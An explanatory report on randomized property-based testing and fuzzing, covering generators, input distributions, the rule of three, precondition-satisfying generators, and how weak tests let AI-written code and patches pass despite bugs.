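# How test inputs limit randomized property checking: generators, shrinking, fuzzing coverage and AI-written harnesses

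## Properties, generators and fuzz harnesses

In property-based testing, a programmer writes a *property*, which is executable code expressing a rule that a program should obey for every valid input. A tool then runs the program on many randomly generated inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. Fuzzing is a related method in which a tool runs a program on very many generated or mutated inputs, usually to provoke a crash. Both methods can find a bug only when some input triggers it, so the value of a run that finds no bugs depends on the inputs as much as on the rule.

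Randomized property checking in its present form comes from a library for the functional programming language Haskell. Claessen and Hughes (2000) presented it in *QuickCheck* as a module of about 300 lines that tests properties, written as ordinary Haskell functions, on random arguments. Reid (2020), in reading notes on that paper also titled *QuickCheck*, says that around 40 languages have their own version. Python programmers mostly learn the method through Hypothesis, a library that David MacIver released in early 2015 and described for a general audience in Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* (2019).

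### Testing insertion into a search tree

A binary search tree stores keys so that a program can find any of them quickly. Each node holds one key and up to two subtrees. Every key in the left subtree is smaller than the node's own key, and every key in the right subtree is larger. An insertion function has to put a new key somewhere that preserves this ordering. Here is one in Python, where a tree is either `None` (empty) or a triple of left subtree, key and right subtree:

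```python
def insert(tree, key):
    if tree is None:
        return (None, key, None)
    left, k, right = tree
    if key < k:
        return (insert(left, key), k, right)
    if key > k:
        return (left, k, insert(right, key))
    return tree              # the key is already there
```

Most programmers would test this first with an example:

```python
def test_insert_example():
    tree = ((None, 2, None), 5, (None, 8, None))
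    assert insert(tree, 6) == (
        (None, 2, None), 5, ((None, 6, None), 8, None))
```

If this test fails, `insert` is wrong, but if it passes, the programmer has learned about only one tree and one key. MacIver complains that people give such tests general names and read them as specifications, when each one describes a single case, with details that may or may not matter.

A property drops the details. One that suits `insert` is that inserting into a valid tree leaves a valid tree:

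```python
def keys(tree):              # all keys, read left to right
    if tree is None:
        return []
    left, k, right = tree
    return keys(left) + [k] + keys(right)

def is_valid(tree):          # each key smaller than the next
    ks = keys(tree)
    return all(a < b for a, b in zip(ks, ks[1:]))

def prop_insert_valid(tree, key):
    assume(is_valid(tree))
    assert is_valid(insert(tree, key))
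```

The `assume` line is a *precondition*, a condition that an input must satisfy before the property applies to it. It excludes broken trees because `insert` isn't required to repair them. This property is a standard one. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020), a tutorial on writing properties, works through search trees, and *Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reuses the tutorial's properties and planted bugs in a platform for comparing property-testing tools.

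The property still needs trees and keys to work on. A *generator* is a program that turns random choices into test inputs:

```python
def gen_tree(size):
    if size == 0 or random() < 0.2:
        return None
    return (gen_tree(size // 2),
            randint(-20, 20),
            gen_tree(size // 2))
```

The weights (one empty tree to four branches) and the halving of the size follow a generator in Claessen and Hughes. They added the size limit because an earlier version, which had no limit and chose a branch twice as often as a leaf, had only a 50% chance of finishing. Every number in such a generator helps determine its *input distribution*, the probability with which it produces each possible input. Claessen and Hughes thought it "meaningless" to discuss random testing without discussing that distribution. They left the distribution to the tester because they saw no good default,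 since nobody knows in advance how people will use a reusable piece of code, and a uniform choice from an infinite set of values does not exist.

### One run, step by step

Suppose the programmer had written `else` instead of `if key > k` in the code above. A key equal to the node's own would then go into the right subtree, and the tree would hold it twice. Keles and colleagues plant a similar bug in Etna, an `insert` that doesn't handle a key that is already present. The example test above still passes with this bug. A property-testing tool would test the code as follows.

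The tool draws an input from the generators, say a tree with 12 at the root and 15 to its left, and the key 3. It checks the precondition, finds the tree out of order, discards the input and draws another. (A generator can also build valid trees directly, which avoids these discards.) The next tree has 4 at the root and 9 to its right, and the key is −7. This tree is valid, so the tool runs `insert` and passes the result to the *oracle*, which is whatever decides that a run has failed. Here the oracle is the final `assert`. The keys are now −7, 4, 9, so the assertion holds, and the tool counts one successful test and draws the next input.

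Some draws later, the tree holds −2, 6 and 11, and the key is 6. The faulty `insert` produces −2, 6, 6, 11, which is not strictly increasing, so the assertion fails. The tool then stops drawing new inputs and starts *shrinking*, which means replacing the failing input with simpler ones that still fail. The programmer may end up seeing only a tree containing 0 and the key 0, which is much easier to think about than the original input.

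If no test fails, the loop ends when the tool reaches its limit, which is 100 tests by default in both QuickCheck for Haskell and Hypothesis for Python. The QuickCheck documentation gives this default and adds that 100 "may not be enough to find all bugs". Claessen and Hughes called their choice of 100 "rather arbitrary", and the changelog of QuickCheck (2026) records no change to it up to version 2.18.0.0, released in February 2026. Hypothesis' *Configuring test settings* also gives a default of 100, though in 2016 MacIver, posting as drmaciver (2016), gave it as 200. Hypothesis's developers explain the present value as a compromise between running time and the chance of missing a bug, in a suite that people run repeatedly. They also report, in the settings reference of the Hypothesis documentation, that they have seen new bugs turn up in the algebra library SymPy after several million examples.

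QuickCheck and Hypothesis differ somewhat in how they manage test runs. QuickCheck's 2018 source code allows ten discarded inputs per successful test before the tool gives up. According to its documentation, Hypothesis does not count discarded inputs towards the test budget, so if half of all inputs fail a precondition, it draws roughly 200 inputs to run 100 tests. It may also stop early, for example after 20 runs if only 20 different inputs exist. It caches earlier failures and tries them before generating new inputs.

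The most obvious oracle, a second function that predicts the answer, is often a poor one. Using list reversal as an example, Hughes objects in the lecture slides for his tutorial that the second function is no easier to write than the first, and that its author will probably make the same mistakes in both. Claessen and Hughes list some better options, including an older version of the program or a slow version simple enough to trust. Often a tester can also check an answer with much less work than it takes to compute it. For example, `is_valid` checks the result without working out where a new key should go.

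### Fuzzing as a property test on bytes

Reid uses "fuzz testing" as another name for what QuickCheck does, and a simple test of MacIver's shows why fuzzing and property testing are hard to distinguish. The test generates an arbitrary string of bytes and passes it to BinaryOrNot, a Python library that guesses whether a file contains text. The property is only that the call raises no error, whatever answer it returns, and a three-byte input made the test fail.

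A fuzzer works on this pattern. Its inputs are byte strings, and since most code does not take raw bytes, somebody has to write a *fuzz harness*, the small program that turns the fuzzer's bytes into calls on the code under test. For the search tree it could be this short:

```python
def harness(data):
    tree = None
    for byte in data:
        tree = insert(tree, byte)
```

The harness acts as a generator, using the fuzzer's bytes in place of random choices. It limits the inputs in the same way, so no key below 0 or above 255 will reach `insert`. The oracle is usually a crash detector. In languages such as C and C++, this alone would miss many bugs, because a program can read or write beyond the end of a buffer without crashing. Testers therefore compile the program with a *sanitizer*, extra instructions that the compiler inserts to turn silent memory errors or undefined behaviour into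 visible failures. The usual property in fuzzing is then "no crash and no sanitizer report".

That property is easy to write but fairly weak. Given the bytes 6, 11, 6, the faulty `insert` builds a tree with a duplicate key, and the harness finishes normally. (About a thousand equal bytes would exceed Python's recursion limit and crash the program, but far from the cause.) Adding the line `assert is_valid(tree)` makes the harness fail on the same three bytes. A harness can check any property its author writes into it, and some tools combine fuzzing with property testing. Keles and colleagues, for example, class the OCaml library Crowbar as a property-testing framework, although it runs on the fuzzer AFL.

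Many fuzzers use *coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that the test inputs have executed, to choose their next inputs. Tests cannot expose bugs in code they never execute, and they can miss bugs in executed code that appear only for untried values.

### Weak properties and weak inputs

A check of this kind can pass a faulty program in two ways. One is that the property may accept wrong behaviour. If `return None` replaces the whole body of `insert`, `prop_insert_valid` still passes on every tree and every key, because an empty tree is a valid tree. Neither more tests nor a better generator will help. The programmer needs another property, such as that the keys after insertion are the old keys together with the new one. *Type-directed Property Testing*, a set of University of Pennsylvania lecture notes, has a more natural example, a sorting function that drops repeated elements.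 Its output is always in order, so the property "the output is sorted" cannot catch the mistake, but a comparison with the standard library's sort catches it at once.

A property can also be good enough to detect a bug that the test inputs never trigger. The duplicate-key bug appears only when the new key is already in the tree. If a valid tree has ten keys between −20 and 20, and the new key is drawn evenly from the integers in that range, the chance of a duplicate is 10 in 41, or about 24%. If the new key is drawn evenly from all 64-bit integers instead, the chance is below one in 10<sup>18</sup>, and a tester could run the property for years and see only passes. The two cases differ only in how much probability the generator gives to the *failing set*, the inputs on which the program violates the property.

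Equally small choices can decide whether a real test finds a bug. MacIver describes a test of Python bindings for the password-hashing library Argon2, which hashed a password and then verified it, using hash lengths from 12 to 1000. Hypothesis reported a failure at length 513, because above 512 the underlying C code hit a fixed-size buffer and the resulting hash no longer matched the password. If the range had ended at 512, a natural number to pick, no number of tests would have found this bug.

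Claessen and Hughes ran into the problem while testing a unification program, which looks for substitutions that make two symbolic terms equal. All their properties passed, but when they looked at the inputs, they found that in over 95% of the cases that counted, one of the two terms was a bare variable, which makes the task trivial. They wrote of a "false sense of security". They found no bugs in the program, but the passing tests had given them very little reason to believe there were none.

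This report is about the second weakness, in the inputs. It is harder to notice because a reviewer can read a property and consider which bugs it would miss, but a generator's output doesn't show which inputs it never produces.

It matters most when people use such checks to accept code that they have not read. Anyone who reads `insert` and asks what happens to an equal key can spot the missing case, even if the tests pass. Someone who merges the code unread has only the passing run to rely on. This can easily happen with code from a language model, because a model can write it faster than anyone can review it. If the same model also wrote the generator, Hughes's worry about writing the same mistake twice may apply to the inputs as well. The code might not handle duplicate keys, and the generator might hardly ever produce them.

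## What a passing run says about the bugs that remain

A program that passes 100 tests may still fail on some inputs. The chance that the tests would reveal such a failure depends on the *failure probability*, *p*, the probability that one generated input makes the program fail. This is the sum of the generator's probabilities of producing each failing input, so it depends on both the program and the generator. For the duplicate-key bug in `insert`, *p* was about 24% with small keys and practically zero with 64-bit keys.

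### The chance of finding a bug

A single generated input passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the tool draws its inputs independently, all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that a run finds at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each test has probability *p* = 0.01 of triggering a bug, the default run of 100 tests misses it with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37, so it finds the bug about 63% of the time. For *p* = 0.0001, it finds the bug about 1% of the time. When *np* is well below 1, where *n* is the number of tests, the chance of detection is close to *np*, so a bug that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests to find.

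| Tests | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The 63% figure recurs whenever *np* = 1. The average is then one failure per run, but more than a third of runs have none. Some bugs are far rarer than any in the table. Hypothesis's developers saw some in SymPy only after several million examples. If *p* is one in three million, about one in 30,000 runs of 100 tests will find the bug.

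### The 3/n bound

A passing run also limits how large *p* can plausibly be. Suppose all *n* tests pass. A tester can ask which values of *p* would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The boundary lies where

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the boundary is at about *p* = 3/*n*. After *n* passing tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*n*.

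Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who want to know how common a complication could be when none of their patients has had it.

For the default 100 tests, the bound is 3%, which is weak. A program that fails on one generated input in 40 still passes 100 tests about 8% of the time. Stronger claims take many more tests. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, calculated that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a million takes about 4.6 million passing tests. (The 3 becomes 4.6 because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.)

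The 95% means that, for any program chosen in advance, a tester who uses the rule will state a false bound at most 5% of the time. The probability that a particular program with a clean run is good also depends on how common good programs were beforehand. Statisticians can include such information as a prior, a probability distribution for *p* chosen before the trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses the role of priors when no failure has occurred.

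### From passing tests to a program that rarely fails

People often infer from *n* passing tests that a program rarely fails, an inference that requires at least four premises: the draws were independent, the test distribution resembles actual use, the oracle catches every failure, and nobody fitted the program to the generator. Every test can pass even if any of these premises is false.

If a server runs the same 100 tests every night with the same random seed, it records 36,500 passes in a year but tries only 100 inputs, so the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 3% on *p*. With a new seed each night and unchanged code, all the passes would count, and the bound would fall below 0.01%. Independence also fails if the program keeps something in memory between tests. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) deals with such programs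 by treating a whole sequence of inputs, starting from a reset, as one test. Fuzzers that make new inputs from old ones need different estimates because their draws are not independent.

The inputs that users supply may also differ from the generator's. Suppose a website stores its visitors' ID numbers in the search tree and calls `insert` on every visit. Most of the keys are then already in the tree, so the faulty `insert` corrupts it repeatedly, while a generator that draws 64-bit keys uniformly would almost never trigger the bug. Because neither rate determines the other, Frankl and colleagues distinguish a bug's *failure rate*, the chance that an input from actual use triggers it, from its *detection rate*, the chance that a test input does.

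In the extreme case, the failing set lies entirely outside the generator's *support*, the set of inputs it can produce with nonzero probability. Suppose a version of `insert` stores each key in a signed byte, which can hold only −128 to 127, so 200 becomes −56. `gen_tree` draws keys only from −20 to 20, so *p* is 0 and no number of tests will detect the bug. The 3/*n* bound still holds, but the tester can't use it to predict what happens when a user inserts 200.

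The distribution of test inputs doesn't have to match use exactly, though. Suppose the generator gives every input at least a fraction *c* of the probability that it has in use. Summing over the failing inputs then shows that the failure rate in use is at most *p*/*c*. With *c* = 0.1, *n* passing tests put the failure rate in use below about 30/*n*. But if users supply even one input that the generator can't produce, no positive *c* satisfies the condition, and the bound doesn't apply.

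A run can reveal only failures that the oracle detects. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, give the example of a function that must return a sorted version of its input without modifying the input. If the test only checks that the result is sorted, a function that sorts the original list in place passes on every input. An oracle may also catch only some of a bug's failures. If it misses nine in ten, a bug with *p* = 0.01 is as hard to find as one with *p* = 0.001, and 100 tests reveal it less than 10% of the time.

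Finally, the argument assumes that nobody shaped the program to suit the generator. A programmer who keeps fixing failures and rerunning the tests until they pass breaks this assumption unintentionally, because the fixes remove bugs that the generator triggers often and leave those it triggers rarely. Testing the finished program on fresh inputs still gives a valid bound on *p*, but a small *p* is now weaker evidence about how often the program will fail in use, because the remaining failures occur on inputs that the generator rarely produces but users may supply often. Hamlet and Taylor make the related point that once someone has corrected the particular faults that tests were aimed at, there is no reason to think the tests have any further significance.

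### Random testing against partition testing

Testers have long argued about whether random inputs are a good choice. The main alternative is partition testing. The tester divides the possible inputs into classes whose members the program should treat alike, such as trees that already contain the new key and trees that don't, and tries at least one input from each class. In 1984 Duran and Ntafos compared random and partition testing by simulation and found little difference, although partition testing looks obviously better.

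Hamlet and Taylor describe Duran and Ntafos's simulation and repeated it with other settings. One of the original cases had 25 classes of inputs. Each class had a 2% chance of having a failure rate of at least 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%. Partition testing, with one input per class, found a failure with probability 0.75, while 25 random inputs did so with probability 0.66. In all of Hamlet and Taylor's variations on this model, random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Running more random tests can also make up the difference, since in Duran and Ntafos's case 32 random tests were as good on average as 25 partition tests.

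The detection formula explains why the gap is so small. Suppose there are *n* equally likely classes, and the failing inputs are exactly those in one class. Partition testing with one input per class always finds the failure. Random testing with *n* inputs has *p* = 1/*n*, so it finds the failure with probability 63% for large *n*. Hamlet and Taylor give this as the limiting case for their simplest model, in which failures are no less common in the classes that random inputs often reach than in the other classes.

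When Hamlet and Taylor made the failure-prone classes harder for random inputs to reach, the gap widened, to 0.71 against 0.48 in one setting. They concluded that partition testing helps only to the extent that it directs more tests to where failures are likely. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that the least experienced programmer wrote, code that has failed before, or code that its designer feels uneasy about. Partition tests were no better than random ones as evidence of reliability. One passing test in each of 100 classes supports only the claim that the program fails less than about once in 25 inputs.

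*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) calls incorrect some of the earlier conclusions that partition testing is inefficient. *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* (Ntafos, 2001) notes that later studies turned to a compromise, giving each class a number of tests proportional to its size.

Frankl and colleagues asked how reliable a program is after its developers have fixed everything the tests exposed. Suppose a program has one bug, with failure rate *q* in use and detection rate *d* in testing. After *T* tests, the expected failure rate is *q*(1 − *d*)<sup>*T*</sup>. Tests that imitate use have *d* = *q*, so tests aimed at likely bugs do better exactly when their *d* is greater than *q*. With *q* = 0.0001, *d* = 0.01 and *T* = 100, aimed tests leave an expected failure rate of about 0.00004, compared with about 0.0001 for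 tests that imitate use. With several bugs, the comparison is less clear, because a method that exposes more failures may mostly expose ones that users rarely encounter.

Finding bugs and estimating how often users will see a failure can require different test inputs. Giving extra weight to awkward inputs is a good way to find bugs, but a direct estimate requires inputs that resemble real use.

### Programs chosen because they passed

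Language models make it easy to write many versions of a program and keep one that passes. This changes what we can infer from a pass, even if the tests are independent and the oracle is perfect.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate programs, of which 200 are correct, 400 have a bug that each test exposes with probability *p* = 0.1, and 400 have a bug with *p* = 0.001. Each candidate gets 100 tests. All the correct programs pass. A program with *p* = 0.1 passes with probability 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.00003, so almost certainly none of those 400 passes. A program with *p* = 0.001 passes with probability 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.905, so about 362 of those 400 pass. In total, about 562 programs pass, of which 200, or about 36%, are correct.

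Testing reduced the average failure probability from about 4% among the candidates to about 0.06% among the survivors. The 3/*n* bound holds for practically every survivor, since 0.001 is well below 3%. But nearly two-thirds of the programs that passed are wrong, because testing removed the programs that fail often and kept those that fail rarely. If users supply the inputs that cause those rare failures more often than the generator does, the survivors will be much less reliable than they looked in testing.

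Running another 100 fresh tests on each survivor raises the share that are correct to only 38%. That share is 58% with 1,000 tests in total and about 99% with 5,000. A better generator could reach about 99% with just the original 100 tests if it produced the rare bugs' failing inputs often enough to raise their *p* from 0.001 to 0.05.

A loop that requests new programs until one passes returns a correct program 36% of the time, however many attempts it is allowed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that imperfect tests limit the accuracy of such loops, whatever the computing budget. It also finds that, on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, a model's accuracy on a single attempt correlates strongly with its rate of false positives, meaning wrong programs that pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports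 the same correlation on versions of these collections with more tests and on a set of contest problems.

Stroebl and colleagues conclude that no number of retries will let a weak model match the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. This can happen in the example above: if only 50 of the 1,000 candidates are correct and the rest divide evenly between the two kinds of bug, only about 10% of the survivors are correct. They also found that the best number of attempts is often below 10 when a wrong answer carries a penalty. If the model cannot solve a problem, each further attempt only makes it more likely that a wrong program will pass.

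Coding agents usually revise a program after seeing which tests failed, rather than simply retrying. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews a controlled experiment on 449 repair tasks, in which models fixed bugs using generated tests and their patches were then checked against unseen tests. Of the first patches that passed the generated tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o (33%) failed the unseen ones. After the models revised their patches against the generated tests, more patches passed those tests, but the share of these that failed the unseen tests rose to 64 of 251 for Claude (about 25%) and 71 of 198 for GPT-4o (about 36%). Wu and colleagues caution that this result concerns one revision loop, and that other kinds of test-guided revision may not make patches worse.

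One can also choose among candidate programs without relying on given tests. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) fuzz one candidate to collect inputs, run all the candidates on them, and sort the candidates into two groups by how they behave. Their tool returns the most central program of the larger group. This method improved results for all four models they tried, but it depends on the candidates making different mistakes. If most of them mishandle duplicate keys in the same way, the tool will probably choose a program with that bug.

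### AI-written programs that passed weak tests

How often wrong programs pass depends on the tests. In 2023, EvalPlus added model-written and mutated inputs to the tests of the HumanEval benchmark and exposed failures that the original tests had missed. Researchers have since done similar work on other kinds of AI-written code.

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o, to simplify or speed up 364 Python programs and to leave unchanged any program they could not safely improve. They used the original program as the oracle and counted a rewrite as wrong if its output differed from the original's on any test input. A fuzzer generated 1,000 inputs for each whole program and 2,000 for each single function, within limits on valid inputs that GPT-4 had inferred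 and people had checked.

Of 4,368 rewrites, 3,538 compiled and did not time out. On fuzzed inputs, 933 of these (26%) behaved differently from the original. Of those 933, 202 (about 22%) had passed all the existing tests. If the other 2,605 rewrites also passed their tests, about 7% of the rewrites that passed were wrong. The models are fairly old, so newer ones may well make fewer mistakes.

The number of existing tests seems to have mattered little. Programs from APPS, a collection of programming problems, averaged 21 tests each, and those from MBPP only 3, but both sets of tests missed about 22% of the wrong rewrites. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the APPS tests may repeat each other. Their own check is also limited, because even if the fuzzer's inputs had been independent draws, 2,000 matching outputs would only put the chance of a difference below about 0.15% per input.

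Larger programs have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch for each issue, and tests check whether the patch solves it. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked coding agents. They then used GPT-5 to write more tests, partly by having it write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then write tests to catch those patches. The new tests rejected about 20% of the collected patches (2,184), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

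In one of their examples, patches for an issue in the web framework Django had to change how it passes a database password to another process, which accepts only strings. The original test used only string passwords. That one restriction put the failing set outside the support of the tests for 25 patches that left out the conversion to a string, so all 25 passed. A test with a non-string password rejected them.

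Part of the 20% may come from tests that are too strict, since a new test can also reject a correct patch. Yu and colleagues read the new tests for all 500 issues and found 53 issues where the tests required details of the reference solution. They corrected those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Leaving out the 53 issues lowers the count to 1,683. Wu and colleagues describe PatchDiff, another audit of the same benchmark, which found that 260 of 877 passing patches behaved differently from the reference solution on some generated input. The PatchDiff researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. A difference in behaviour is often hard to judge if the issue never described what should happen.

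Other results suggest that wrong programs seldom pass strong tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that adding generated tests to 257 programming problems cut the average share of wrong solutions that pass from 8.3% to 2.1%. For 134 of the problems, though, the added tests also rejected some solutions that had counted as correct. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses problems from programming contests, whose organisers design tests to eliminate wrong solutions. Of 216 AI-written patches that passed such tests but differed from the known fix, only 4 were wrong.

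## Inputs that must satisfy a precondition

`gen_tree` chooses each key independently, so most of its trees fail the precondition of `prop_insert_valid` and the tool discards them. Discarding trees takes time and changes the distribution of the remaining inputs, which can greatly lower *p*.

### What discarding costs

*Rejection sampling* means drawing inputs until one satisfies a condition. Suppose a fraction *q* of the raw inputs is valid, and let *D* be the average number of draws per valid input. The first draw always happens, and with probability 1 − *q* it fails and the tool has to start again, so

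*D* = 1 + (1 − *q*)*D*,

which gives *D* = 1/*q*.

Suppose a function needs a sorted list, and the generator fills each list with *k* distinct random numbers. The numbers can come in *k*! equally likely orders, and only one is increasing, so *q* = 1/*k*!. On average, the generator must produce 120 lists to get a valid list of 5 numbers, and 3,628,800 to get a valid list of 10. At a million lists per second, 100 tests on lists of 10 would take about six minutes, and 100 tests on lists of 15 would take about four years.

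Most generators also vary the length, which hides the problem. If a generator picks each length from 0 to 10 equally often, about a quarter of its lists are valid. That is well within QuickCheck's discard limit, so the run would finish normally. But short lists pass the check far more often than long ones:

| Length | Share of raw lists | Share of valid lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 36.8% |
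| 2 | 9.1% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | 63.6% | 1.9% |

The average length falls from 5 to 1. A bug that appears only in lists of five or more numbers now has a *p* of at most 0.37%, so a run of 100 tests misses it at least 69% of the time.

### How rare valid inputs are

Among random inputs, search trees are as rare as sorted lists because their keys must also be in order. A tree with *k* distinct random keys is valid with probability 1/*k*!. *We've Got You Covered* (LaFontaine, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of discarded inputs at roughly 95% for a default generator when a test needs search trees with at least three elements.

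The filter also makes the duplicate-key bug much harder to find. `gen_tree(4)` produces trees with up to seven keys and about four on average. About 26% of them are valid, but 78% of the valid trees are empty, and the average valid tree holds 0.43 keys. If the new key is drawn uniformly from the integers −20 to 20, it is already in the tree with probability 0.43/41, so *p* is about 1%, compared with 24% for trees with ten keys.

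Red-black trees are rarer still. A red-black tree is a search tree whose nodes are coloured according to rules that keep it roughly balanced: the root is black, no red node has a red child, and every path from the root to an empty subtree passes the same number of black nodes. A tree with three keys can have five shapes, each with eight colourings, and only 2 of these 40 combinations obey the rules. The keys must also be in order, as they are in 1 of their 6 possible arrangements, so one tree in 120 is valid if all combinations are equally likely.

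C programs are a much harder case. In C, an operation such as overflowing a signed integer has *undefined behaviour*, meaning the language standard sets no requirement on what happens next. Testers often compile one program at two optimisation levels and compare the output, but a difference shows a compiler bug only if the program has no undefined behaviour. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the chance that a random syntax tree meets the language specification as vanishingly low, and the chance for a random string of characters as lower still. Rejection sampling also needs a check that always finishes, and no program can decide for every C program whether it is free of undefined behaviour.

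### Building valid inputs directly

A generator can avoid discards by keeping track of which values are still allowed. For a search tree, it only has to pass down the range that each subtree's keys must lie in. Goldstein, Peleg and colleagues (2025), in *The Search for Constrained Random Generators*, give such a generator, which looks like this in Python:

```python
def gen_bst(lo, hi):
    if lo > hi or random() < 0.2:
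        return None
    k = randint(lo, hi)
    return (gen_bst(lo, k - 1), k, gen_bst(k + 1, hi))
```

Every tree from `gen_bst(-20, 20)` is valid, so the tool discards nothing. The average tree holds about 13 keys. The duplicate-key bug now has a *p* of about 31%, some thirty times higher than with the filtered trees.

Csmith, which Yang, Chen and colleagues presented in 2011, applies the same idea to C compilers. It builds a random program piece by piece from the grammar of C and tracks facts such as what each pointer may point to. It adds a piece only if these facts show that the piece is safe. Where safety depends on values known only at run time, Csmith adds a check to the program. For example, it replaces a division with a call to a function that first checks that the divisor isn't zero.

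This caution also limits which bugs Csmith can find. If the generated programs wrap their additions in checks, they may never trigger a bug in how the compiler optimises plain signed addition. Yu and colleagues point out that such a generator tests only whether the compiler is correct on the programs the generator can produce. CsmithEdge, a 2022 extension, handles undefined behaviour less conservatively to find more compiler bugs.

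Writing generators like these takes effort. Developers in a study that LaFontaine and colleagues cite called the work "tedious" and "high-effort".

### Soundness and completeness

A generator is *sound* if every input it can produce satisfies the precondition, and *complete* if it can produce every input that does. A generator with both qualities has exactly the valid inputs as its support. These are Goldstein and colleagues' definitions. (Yu and colleagues use "soundness" for completeness.)

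`gen_tree` is unsound, and filtering out its invalid trees cuts the *p* of the duplicate-key bug to 1%, so about a third of runs of 100 tests miss the bug. Removing the filter is worse, because about 74% of the trees from `gen_tree(4)` are invalid and the property fails on all of them. Inserting a key never puts the other keys in order. There would be about 280 false alarms for each genuine failure, and since the tool stops at the first failure, the programmer would almost always see a false alarm.

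Incompleteness is harder to notice. *Covering All the Bases* (Zhou, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) discusses a search-tree generator whose author left out the random choice to stop early. Deleting `or random() < 0.2` from `gen_bst` reproduces this mistake. The generator then stops only when a range is empty, so `gen_bst(-20, 20)` always returns a tree with all 41 keys. The trees still vary in shape, and all of them are valid.

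An `insert` that returns the tree unchanged would pass both properties on every one of these tests, although a single test on an empty tree would expose the bug. The result is a valid tree, and its keys are the old keys plus the new one, because any new key between −20 and 20 was already there.

LaFontaine and colleagues note that tools such as QuickCheck report how many inputs fail the precondition, which shows when a generator is too permissive, but give no similar feedback about valid inputs it can't produce. The discard rate in this example is zero, which looks ideal but doesn't show whether the generator misses valid inputs.

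### Deriving a generator from rules

Since a precondition already describes the valid inputs, several tools try to turn it into a generator automatically. QuickChick, a property-testing tool for the proof assistant Rocq, starts from an *inductive relation*, a set of rules that say when something holds. Two rules are enough for search trees:

- The empty tree is valid between any two bounds.
- A tree with key *x* is valid between *lo* and *hi* if *x* lies between them, its left subtree is valid between *lo* and *x* − 1, and its right subtree is valid between *x* + 1 and *hi*.

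The derived generator chooses one of the rules at random. If it chooses the first, it returns an empty tree. If it chooses the second, it works through the conditions in order, drawing *x* from the range and then calling itself twice with the new bounds. This generator is much like `gen_bst`. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that it also needs a limit on recursion, called fuel. If the fuel runs out, the generator returns no value.

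QuickChick derives a generator almost instantly because it walks through the rules only once, but the programmer may have more work to do. Goldstein and colleagues tried 32 preconditions and had to write some as inductive relations first. For ten, they also had to invoke a procedure that merges two conditions on the same value. Another precondition gave an effective generator only when its conditions were in a particular order.

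Specimen is a port of QuickChick to Lean, a programming language and theorem prover. Ng and colleagues extended Specimen to produce correctness proofs along with its generators.

### Synthesizing a generator from a predicate

Programmers more often write a precondition as a function that returns true or false, like `is_valid`. Palamedes, a tool by Goldstein and colleagues that is also for Lean, takes such a function and searches for a generator together with a proof that the generator is sound and complete.

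The search matches parts of the condition with ways to generate values. The condition "*a* equals 1" produces a generator that always returns 1. An "or" produces a random choice between two generators, so "*a* equals 1 or *a* equals 2" returns either 1 or 2. When one value depends on another, Palamedes generates them in sequence. For "*a* equals *j* + 3, where *j* is 1 or 2", it draws *j* and then adds 3.

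A function that checks a recursive condition on a tree usually works through the whole tree and reduces it to one answer. Functional programmers call this operation a *fold*. The reverse operation, an *unfold*, grows a tree from a starting value. Palamedes rewrites the condition as a fold and then looks for an unfold that reverses it step by step. For search trees, the starting value is the pair (*lo*, *hi*). Each step either stops with an empty tree or chooses a key *x* and continues with (*lo*, *x* − 1) on the left and (*x* + 1, *hi*) on the right.

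The first version of a generator may still have to retry. It might choose to add a key before checking whether the range is empty. Palamedes moves such checks ahead of the random choice where it can, which is why the search-tree generator starts with the test `lo > hi`. Lean then checks the proof, so a mistake in the search can't produce a wrong generator.

Palamedes found generators for 30 of the 32 preconditions, and took less than three seconds for 80% of the 32. The slowest, for red-black trees, took about 50 seconds. Only three of the generators may have to retry, including those for red-black trees and for AVL trees, another kind of balanced search tree. Palamedes failed on two conditions about repeated elements in a list because its search couldn't rewrite them in the form it needs.

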